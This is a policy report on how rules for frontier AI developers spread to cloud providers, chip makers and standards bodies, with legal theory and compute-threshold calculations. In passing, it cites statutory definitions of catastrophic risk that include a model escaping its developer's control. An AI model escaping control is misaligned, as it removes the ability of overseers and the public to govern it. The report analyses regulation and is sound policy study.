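# How rules for frontier AI developers spread to cloud providers, chip makers and standards bodies

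## Frontier developers, their suppliers and the rules on them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Since 2023 governments have written rules for these companies, mostly out of concern that a powerful model could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks or escape its developer's control. Three American states and the European Union now have such laws.

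Frontier developers buy or rent computing power ("compute"), train on chips that mostly come from other companies, and rely on technical standards and outside testers to show that they have met their duties. A law on developers can therefore change what these other organisations do, even if it does not mention them. A handful of chip makers and cloud companies serve almost every developer, so a rule that affects these suppliers also affects nearly all developers.

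### From chip to customer

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, depends on many other companies. Anthropic trains it on three kinds of AI chip: Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A chip's designer decides how fast it runs, how it links to other chips and whether it can report its location. None of the three designers runs a chip factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and for the finest circuits it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

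The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where companies called compute providers rent out the computing power. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which specialise in AI chips. A provider knows where each chip is, who rents it and for how long, but usually does not know what the customer is computing, and many customers would leave if it did. Some developers own their machines rather than renting them, as xAI does in Memphis.

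The developer controls training, choosing the data, the model's design and the method. Legislators measure the size of a training run by counting arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, and California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, one chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Nobody can rent on that scale without the provider noticing, which explains much of the interest in enforcing rules through compute providers.

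Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. If the developer rents its machines, the weights are stored in the cloud provider's buildings, so protecting them depends on the provider's security as well as the developer's.

Outsiders may test a model before its release. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier-AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The paper lists five companies that have agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do such testing: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. After release, Anthropic sells Claude through its own app and programming interface, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud provider that sells a model holds the customer's account and can close it.

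Several of these companies have more than one role. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents them to other developers and trains its own Gemini models. It also sells its cloud customers access to Claude, which is made by Anthropic, a rival that Google partly owns. Amazon also owns a share of Anthropic, and it designs Trainium chips, runs the largest cloud and trains the Nova models. Microsoft rents out compute, holds a large stake in OpenAI and builds its own models, which is why it is among the five companies above. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them and publishes the Nemotron models, which anyone can download.

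### The laws on developers

California went first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The act sets up two tiers, according to its text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

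The lower tier covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The upper tier covers "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with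 a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Under the act's wording, a smaller company above the compute threshold still has the lower tier's duties, although CSIS treats the $500 million threshold as a condition of coverage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then replaced its text. The amending bill repeats California's definitions almost word for word, along with the ten topics that a safety framework must address. New York tightened some points. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of who owns it and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large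 developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 7 July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces many of its core duties to the California and New York acts. The main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which neither California nor New York requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework don't begin until 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

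The European Union's AI Act covers more models. CSIS puts the lower threshold for its duties on general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP and the upper one at 10^25, and the EU's AI Office can also place a smaller model in the upper tier if it judges the risk to be systemic. The act states the upper-tier duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out what developers should do to meet them. The difference in thresholds is large in practice. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, which found three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both figures are probably too low, since developers seldom publish their training compute.

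| Rule | Who it covers | Core duties | Start | Does it bind suppliers? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports; incident reports in 15 days; safety framework (large developers) | 1 January 2026 | No | AGORA; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports; incident reports in 72 hours; safety framework and ownership statement (large developers) | 1 January 2027 | No | New York State Senate |
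| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports; safety framework and yearly outside audit (large developers) | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Auditors only | Latham & Watkins; Crowell & Moring; CSIS |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^23 FLOP; more duties above 10^25 or by designation | Technical documentation and copyright policy; upper tier adds model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | No; light duties for firms that retrain a model | CSIS, except dates |

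No law in the table puts a duty on compute providers or chip makers as such. This was a choice, at least in California, where Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have bound the operators of computing clusters. He vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS reports that in Brussels, even the legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered duties on compute providers.

The wording of the state laws also mostly excludes suppliers. California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which fits fairly well with what a cloud does when it sells Claude. But the duties that come with deployment fall on the frontier developer, and a company becomes one only by training a model. New York's act is less clear in its penalty clause on ownership statements, which applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without a current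 statement. The clause seems more likely to cover only large developers, since only they have to file, but its wording might also reach a cloud with a data centre in New York.

The rules are harder to apply to companies with several roles. Both states define an affiliate as a company under common control, so Google DeepMind counts the revenue of its whole parent group. Anthropic does not count Amazon's revenue, because a minority stake does not normally give control, but it passes $500 million on its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each earn far more than $500 million, so any of them becomes a large frontier developer when it first trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Even then, its duties concern only its own models, and neither act would require Amazon to check the developers who rent its servers.

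### Congress, and the separate rules on chips

Congress had passed no law on the safety duties of frontier developers by early December 2026. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The nearest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues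 (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Congress cleared one bill that matters to compute providers, though it has no bearing on safety in model training. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that the bill speeds up permits for power plants and data centres and makes large technology users help pay for grid upgrades.

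Trade controls affect suppliers far more. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to hold back Chinese military and AI capabilities. These controls depend on the chip's power, destination and user, not on the developer's safety practices. Lau and colleagues write that on 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

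Trade controls and developer laws can lead to the same behaviour. A cloud provider that starts verifying its customers' identities might be preparing for an AI safety law, or it might only want to avoid renting chips to a banned buyer. In November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The announcement came shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, amid allegations that chips had leaked to China, so trade controls are much more likely to be the cause.

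### How a rule could travel from developer to supplier

Three terms help distinguish such cases. An *institutional field* is a set of organisations that deal with one another, watch one another and share rules. Frontier developers form one field and chip makers another. A *spillover* is a change that a rule causes in organisations outside the field it was written for. If SB 53 led a cloud provider to guard stored model weights more closely, that would be a spillover. New York's copying of SB 53 is not a spillover, because the copy binds the same developers. A *regulatory intermediary* is an organisation between the regulator and the regulated company that checks, reports or enforces for the regulator. Banks do this when they screen customers for money laundering.

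The definition of spillover requires causation, which is hard to establish because two similar rules may have a common origin. CSIS doubts that the European Union exported its model of developer law to the United States, and points instead to people who worked on both sides. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. These overlaps make a shared origin plausible, but one text may also have shaped the other. The evidence of direct influence is much better for New York, where whole definitions match California's word for word. Few claims about cloud companies or chip makers have such clear evidence. Causation is even harder to establish for a company like Google, because its cloud division could adopt a safety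 practice from its own AI laboratory with no law involved.

A rule for developers can reach a supplier through five channels:

1. A law binds the supplier directly. SB 1047 would have done this to the operators of computing clusters.

2. A law makes the supplier a checker. The usual form is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, an idea from banking: the cloud must verify who its customers are and keep or report what it learns. SB 1047 would have used this channel too, so one statute can use both.

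3. A contract passes the duty on, which lawyers call flow-down. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A developer that keeps its weights on rented machines can hardly do so without promises from the cloud. Contracts can also carry expectations towards the developer's customers: Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, told businesses outside the act that they might feel it through checks on vendors. That was a lawyers' forecast, made before the act had taken effect.

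4. Firms copy a practice or sign a commitment. Safety frameworks began this way, as voluntary documents that developers published before any state required them, and a cloud or chip company can adopt the same promises.

5. A law leaves the detail to standards or auditors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act tell large developers to explain how they use national and international standards, but neither act supplies those standards. Illinois requires an audit, so someone has to decide what a competent auditor of a frontier developer looks like.

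## How a rule crosses from one industry to another: theories and measured cases

Sociologists, lawyers and economists have offered several explanations for why an organisation would follow a rule that a legislature wrote for someone else. It may copy others, depend on a company that the rule binds, fear liability, or find it too expensive to run two versions of a product. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for cloud providers, chip makers and standards bodies. The laws on frontier developers are less than two years old, too new to test these forecasts, so the best measurements come from data protection and banking.

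### Why organisations grow alike

DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of similarity among organisations. It described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations that others depend on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train in similar schools and carry the same habits from one employer to the next. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives an example from Powell's early teaching days, when colourfully dressed students would change into muted business clothes in the bathroom before a job interview.

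Forty years later, Powell (2023), in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, summarised the theory in 75 words. Where fierce competition eliminates poor performers, similar firms become more alike. Elsewhere, organisations in a well-structured field may also become more alike if they answer to the same regulator, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if professionals and certifiers are active among them.

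Chip makers compete hard on speed, price and power use, which buyers can measure, so they have little reason to copy a developer's safety practices unless a law or a large customer pushes them. A model's safety is much harder to measure, which may explain why developers imitated one another's safety frameworks before any state required them. Clouds fall in between, because customers can compare their prices but can't see how well they guard their servers. Customers therefore rely on certificates, and the security staff who earn those certificates for one cloud often move to another. As a result, security practices should reach clouds more easily than, say, tests of a model's knowledge of pathogens. Standards bodies should feel the most normative pressure, since professionals employed by developers, clouds and chip makers do much of their committees' work.

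The first hypothesis in *The Iron Cage Revisited* is that the more one organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it. This implies that most AI developers should pick up habits from Nvidia and the large clouds, rather than the reverse, because they need those companies more than those companies need any one developer. A neocloud with two or three large tenants is an exception, because it can hardly refuse if one of them asks for a new security procedure.

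The theory is hard to apply to spread between industries, however, because DiMaggio and Powell count key suppliers and regulators as members of a field, along with the organisations that make similar products. By that definition OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia share one field, so a practice that moves from OpenAI to Amazon stays within it. In his lecture Powell still listed contagion between fields as an open question. He also objected that coercive pressure, as the original paper describes it, can look much like ordinary dependence on someone else's resources, and that the three pressures can work against each other when professions clash. For instance, a cloud provider's compliance lawyers might want to record what customers compute, while its privacy staff want to record nothing.

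### When a neighbouring field changes

*Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2010) defines fields more narrowly and focuses on the ties between them. Members of a field broadly agree on what is at stake, who holds power and which moves are acceptable. Two fields are "proximate" if they have recurring ties and one routinely affects the other. The tie is vertical if one field has formal authority over the other, and horizontal if they depend on each other without such authority. California's attorney general therefore has a vertical tie to frontier developers, while cloud providers and chip makers have horizontal ties to them.

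A large change in one field usually has little effect on neighbouring fields, because the leading organisations there have the money and government allies to carry on as before. When a field does fall into crisis, Fligstein and McAdam think the cause is much more often a shock from a neighbouring field than a quarrel inside. Once its members no longer know which rules apply, they look for new ones, and neighbouring fields are a convenient and fairly trusted source.

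By this standard, a duty to publish transparency reports should barely disrupt a large cloud provider, but an order to take a model offline would be much more disruptive to a provider that sells it. Chip makers have been unsettled since the export controls of 2022, so they are probably open to new rules, but the closest precedents for those rules come from trade law. Standards bodies will probably borrow the most, because they have no settled method for judging frontier models, and the most likely source is the developers' own safety frameworks.

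Fligstein and McAdam also expect organisations to move into the openings that major legislation creates, which fits Illinois's demand for outside auditors. They think the bodies that industries set up to govern themselves, such as trade associations and accreditors, mostly protect their strongest members. If they are right, a standards committee full of staff from large developers might write standards that large developers already meet.

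The boundaries of a field can also shift with the issue. Fligstein and McAdam give the example of America's 2,500 four-year colleges, which normally compete in small groups of similar institutions but would probably unite against a bill that threatened the tax status of all of them. SB 1047 could have united developers and the operators of computing clusters in the same way. This flexibility is also the theory's main weakness for forecasting. The theory gives no measure of how big a shock must be to matter, so almost any later change in a neighboring field can count as an effect of the shock.

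### Making a third party responsible

Legal scholars ask when the state should deliberately enlist a neighbouring industry to stop misconduct. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts is a gatekeeper, and so is a cloud provider that refuses to rent machines to a dangerous customer. The article sets four conditions for this kind of liability. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer. The gatekeeper must have too little private incentive to step in. The gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer could turn to other suppliers. Finally, the law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

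Cloud providers meet these conditions only in part. New York's top penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation is small beside the roughly $140 million it costs to rent computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and it matters even less to a foreign developer whom the state cannot reach. Providers already check customers for fraud and unpaid bills, but they have less commercial reason to turn away a dangerous customer who pays on time. It is less clear that a provider can stop a training run. Few can offer 30,000 chips at once, so a refusal from the largest would hurt a developer that rents, but one that owns its machines can train without them. How well a provider can detect violations depends on what the law requires it to look for. It would almost certainly notice a frontier training run, but it usually can't tell what the model is for.

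A chip maker can refuse to sell, but after the sale it normally has nothing left to withhold unless the chip reports back to it. Standards bodies are poor gatekeepers because a developer doesn't need anything from them unless a law makes their certificate a condition of doing business.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that because gatekeeper liability supplements the liability of the individuals and companies that do the wrong, it makes sense only if the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. That is especially hard to show when a new duty is added to older ones. Cloud providers already have to obey export controls and sanctions, so a law that made them check customers for AI safety would have to add enough benefit to those existing checks to justify its extra cost.

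AI also has more than one possible gatekeeper. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, criticises earlier scholars for assuming that a single gatekeeper watches each transaction, when several usually do and depend on one another. A training run might involve a chip maker, a reseller, a cloud provider and an auditor. Each could catch problems the others miss, or skip checks because it assumes someone else has done them.

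Regulators can get a similar result through contracts. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require firms to reserve the right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. This saves a regulator money, but a badly designed scheme gives private companies a lot of power with little accountability. A cloud provider could receive such terms from a developer and pass them on to its own contractors.

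*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, offers a general model of these arrangements. It places an intermediary between the regulator and the target. The regulator uses the intermediary because it has something the regulator lacks, such as expertise, staff, independence or access to the target. The intermediary also has its own interests, and the target may win it over. Lennart Heim and colleagues later applied the model to compute providers.

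In this model, cloud providers are attractive intermediaries because they can see how many chips a customer uses, but their other business interests make them risky. Google, for example, would be checking its rival Anthropic. Chip makers fit the role less well because after a sale they have little access to the developer being regulated. Standards bodies and auditors fit it better because they can turn a vague duty into something a regulator can check, though the people with the expertise to do this often work for the developers.

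### What happened when banks had to check their customers

American banks have had screening duties of this kind for decades. In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined whether these duties led banks near the Mexican border to drop customers. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 400 banks, including those with branches in the border region. An estimated 80% of the border banks (margin of error 11 percentage points) had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The same estimated share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew more attention from regulators.

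The 80% is the share of banks that closed at least some accounts, so it doesn't show how many customers lost one. Some closures were presumably an intended result of the law. The survey also relied on the banks' explanations, and a bank that dropped an unprofitable client might prefer to blame regulators. But the second answer is hard to dismiss, since the banks themselves named regulatory attention as the reason.

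A rough calculation shows why a bank would turn away honest customers. It gains from an account only if

profit before checks > cost of checks + (chance of a violation × penalty).

Suppose a bank earns $600 a year from an account and spends $300 on checks. If one such customer in 20,000 is a criminal and the bank would pay a $10 million penalty for missing him, the expected penalty is $500 per account. Keeping each account then costs $800, more than it earns, so the bank should close all 20,000, including the 19,999 held by customers who aren't criminals.

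A cloud with the same checking costs and risks also earns $600 from a university laboratory that rents $6,000 of computing time at a 10% margin, so it should drop the laboratory. At the same margin, it earns $14 million from a frontier developer that pays $140 million, enough to cover a great deal of checking. These numbers are assumptions, but the direction of the effect is fairly robust. If a duty to check comes with heavy penalties and covers every customer, small and foreign customers are the most likely to lose service, even though the law is about the largest ones. A high compute threshold would avoid much of this by exempting small customers from the checks.

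### Complying where no law applies

A company may also voluntarily apply a rule in other markets because one product for everyone is cheaper than two. Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School calls the European version of this the "Brussels effect", first in a 2012 article and then in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. She gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction making the rules needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to its consumers. The company's product or conduct must be "non-divisible", meaning that legal, technical or economic obstacles make it impractical to follow a different rule elsewhere.

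How far a rule spreads among AI suppliers depends largely on divisibility, or how easily they can offer different versions in different markets. Nvidia has designed weaker chips for China alone when the market was worth it, although the expense of designing a chip seems to favor one version for the world. Cloud providers sell computing power by region and can easily write separate terms for Europe, but they have good reason to run much the same security system everywhere. A technical standard is a single text that anyone can adopt, so it spreads most easily of the three, though its adoption may be voluntary.

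In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that either the European Union or the United States will manage to impose its AI rules on the world. They expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because other countries have too much at stake to accept foreign rules. Companies can also move the regulated activity to another country. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and European readers could still use the service. A developer could likewise train a model abroad.

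Lancieri and colleagues point out that evading a country's rules is cheap for digital services but expensive for businesses with large physical assets there. Suppliers that own data centres are therefore less mobile in this respect. A government can also regulate its own companies' operations abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes American companies produce data under a warrant wherever they store it. The rule applied to Microsoft's European data centres because the company is American, not because of a Brussels effect.

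Bechtold had already helped to measure a spillover in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), written with Christian Peukert and two other co-authors. It examines the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018. Most websites load code from other companies, for advertising or for counting visitors, and each request to those companies' servers can carry data about the visitor. The study recorded these requests on more than 110,000 websites, from 12 months before the GDPR took effect until six months after. Websites made substantially fewer requests once it was in force, even if they served audiences outside the EU and had no legal duty to change. The cuts were largest among less popular sites and for requests that involved personal data. Google lost less business than other suppliers, so its market share rose.

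Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured the effect on suppliers in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked the outside technology that more than 27,000 popular websites used for visitors from the EU. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

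Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) found much less spillover. The "California effect" is the American counterpart of the Brussels effect, named after California's strict car emission standards, which some manufacturers met nationwide. Frankenreiter examined how American online services changed their privacy policies around the time of the GDPR. Many wrote separate terms for European users and left Americans with weaker protection. If one policy for everyone were cheaper, Americans should have received the new European rights too.

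The studies probably reached different results because they measured different things. Peukert and his co-authors looked at what a website's software does. A small site usually runs one version of its code, so removing a tracker for Europeans removes it for everyone, and the owner may not know whether the GDPR covers the site. Frankenreiter looked at legal promises, and a lawyer can quickly add a section that applies only to European users. A written right to delete one's data also creates work each time someone uses it, so a company has a reason to offer it only where the law requires it.

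The website study has a weakness that affects any research on spillover. Researchers would normally compare websites under the law with similar ones outside it, but that comparison is unreliable if the law changes both groups. The evidence then rests largely on timing, and the GDPR wasn't the only event affecting online privacy in the spring of 2018. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the harvesting of Facebook users' data for political campaigns, broke two months before the GDPR took effect and could have made website owners everywhere more careful. The scandal doesn't explain Frankenreiter's result very well, though, since worried companies could have improved their American terms too.

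For AI suppliers, this suggests looking for spillovers first in engineering that serves every customer. If a European duty led a cloud provider to encrypt stored model weights differently, the change could easily reach its American customers. A contractual promise to help European developers with their paperwork could stay in Europe. The study by Johnson and his co-authors also suggests that a spillover may help the largest suppliers while hurting small ones, and that it may disappear within months if no regulator keeps watching.

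### Who decides what compliance means

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, showed that a rule can change as it spreads from one organisation to the next. American civil rights law bans discrimination at work but doesn't specify how employers should comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers recommended to one another. Over time judges began to treat these arrangements as evidence of fair treatment, even where they did little for employees. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which companies help to create the meaning of the law that regulates them.

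She and her colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such arrangements over the period. The study examined judges' reasoning, not how much discrimination took place.

The laws on frontier developers leave similar gaps, since large developers mostly decide for themselves what makes a safety framework adequate. If Edelman is right, a standards body will probably start from what the leading developers already do, and a regulator may later accept the standard as proof of compliance. A cloud provider might comply by showing a security certificate it already holds. Chip makers should have the least freedom to decide what counts as compliance, because a rule about processing power or location leaves less to interpret. The documents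 and job titles that a developer's rule requires can therefore spread widely to other companies without the practice they were meant to support.

### Research on AI as a field

Researchers have only begun to apply field theory to AI governance. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues sent questionnaires to 12 decision makers in universities, government, business and civil society. Most felt able to make changes in their own organisations, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside them. The study relies on a very small group's reports of their own influence, and Mackenzie and colleagues present it as preliminary, ending with hypotheses for others to test.

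*A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (Larsen, 2021) offers a way to judge how settled an AI field is, based on the maturity of the technology, its data and its autonomy, together with the surrounding laws, standards and professional norms. Larsen applies it to facial recognition in the United States. His idea that a field with few rules moves fast but invites more conflict seems to fit frontier AI. However, the paper is conceptual and does not estimate the effect of any rule.

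Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* comes closer to addressing how rules spread. It describes "cross-pollination" among lawmakers and standards bodies through conferences, lobbying and direct contact. For example, members of Congress have spoken with one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and the US standards institute NIST has worked with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on a catalogue of AI tools and metrics. Ideas could spread through these contacts, but Gasser does not trace a particular rule through them. None of the three works measures whether a law on developers changed how a cloud provider or chip maker behaved.

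### A four-part test

Without such a measurement, a claim of spillover must rely on individual cases. Four checks, drawn from the theories and studies above, help distinguish spillover from coincidence.

1. **The supplier's rule came later.** The clock should start when suppliers could first see the developers' rule coming. The EU adopted the GDPR two years before it took effect, and a website that removed its trackers a month early may still have been responding to it.

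2. **Someone can show the channel.** A contract clause, a statute, a committee's records or an engineer who changed employers would do. It isn't enough that both companies work in AI.

3. **The content matches in ways that chance would not produce.** An unusual threshold or a shared run of odd wording is good evidence, such as the technical definition of a computing cluster that SB 1047 took almost word for word from a federal executive order of 2023. A promise to "know your customer" is weak evidence, since any company could have taken it from banking.

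4. **Rival causes are weaker.** For clouds and chip makers the main rivals are export controls, ordinary security needs and demands from customers. The reach of a practice often helps to tell them apart. If a cloud checks only buyers with links to China, trade law is the likely cause. If it checks everyone who rents enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run, wherever they are, a law on developers becomes a much better explanation.

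A strict reading of the evidence will miss some real spillovers, because contracts between developers and cloud providers are mostly confidential and outsiders may never see how a rule spread. The lack of a visible contract should therefore count less against a spillover than evidence that the cloud provider adopted the practice years before anyone proposed the developers' rule, in which case the rule did not cause it.

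## Laws that put duties on computing clusters, and later laws that left them out

American policymakers have twice tried to regulate the owners of large computing clusters along with the developers who train models on them, first through President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and then through California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and President Trump revoked the order less than four months later. Later laws on developers kept the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, but not its duties on clusters.

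### The executive order's reporting duties

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies that were developing a powerful general-purpose model, or showed that they intended to, had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights, and explain how they protected the training process and the weights from attackers. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully.

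Cluster owners had a much lighter duty. They had to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, but not who rented it or what for. (The order dealt with the identity of foreign cloud customers in a separate provision.)

The duty on developers began at 10^26 training operations, or at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. These figures applied only until Commerce set its own.

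The network condition is there because training spreads one model over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips are idle much of the time. A warehouse of web servers might have the same total computing power as an AI cluster and still be almost useless for training a frontier model.

The two thresholds fit together. At full speed, a cluster that just meets the definition reaches 10^26 operations in

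10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of that speed the same run takes 28.9 days. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 100,000 H100s in the 16-bit format common in training. xAI's first cluster in Memphis, which opened in 2024 with about that many, would have been right at the reporting threshold. But H100s do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, and the order did not specify which format to count, so an owner of 50,000 might also have had to report.

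A smaller cluster can also train a frontier model, but more slowly. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could finish such a run in about three months, but its 16-bit peak is 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so its owner would not have had to report it. The government would have heard about the run only from the developer. An owner could also have avoided reporting by putting 60,000 chips in each of two data centres and joining them with a fast link, because the order counted only machines in the same data centre.

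Commerce began collecting this information in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The proposal kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. H100 clusters commonly use 400-gigabit links, so the change would mostly have exempted older data centres. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

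Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order showed that governments can administer compute-based reporting and that cloud providers can do the reporting. That claim seems too strong, because the order lasted less than 15 months and the permanent rule never took effect. Ansari also accepts that nobody tested how complete the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something. Owners counted their own chips, and the government had no independent technical way to check the figures. The order is better evidence that officials could write a definition of a cluster that others found usable, since California soon adopted it.

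### What SB 1047 asked of cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a computing cluster in nearly the same words as the order:

| Part of the definition | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter" | "a set of machines" |
| Network | "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second" |
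| Capacity | "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second | "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of at least 10^20 operations per second |
| Use | "for training AI" | "can be used for training artificial intelligence" |

"Transitively connected" means that if machine A is linked to B, and B to C, then A and C count as connected. Two drafters might have settled on 10^20 independently, but probably not on this term and the same network speed as well. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill used the same model threshold as Biden's order. But California left out the words about a single data centre, so the pair of linked data centres would probably have counted as one cluster.

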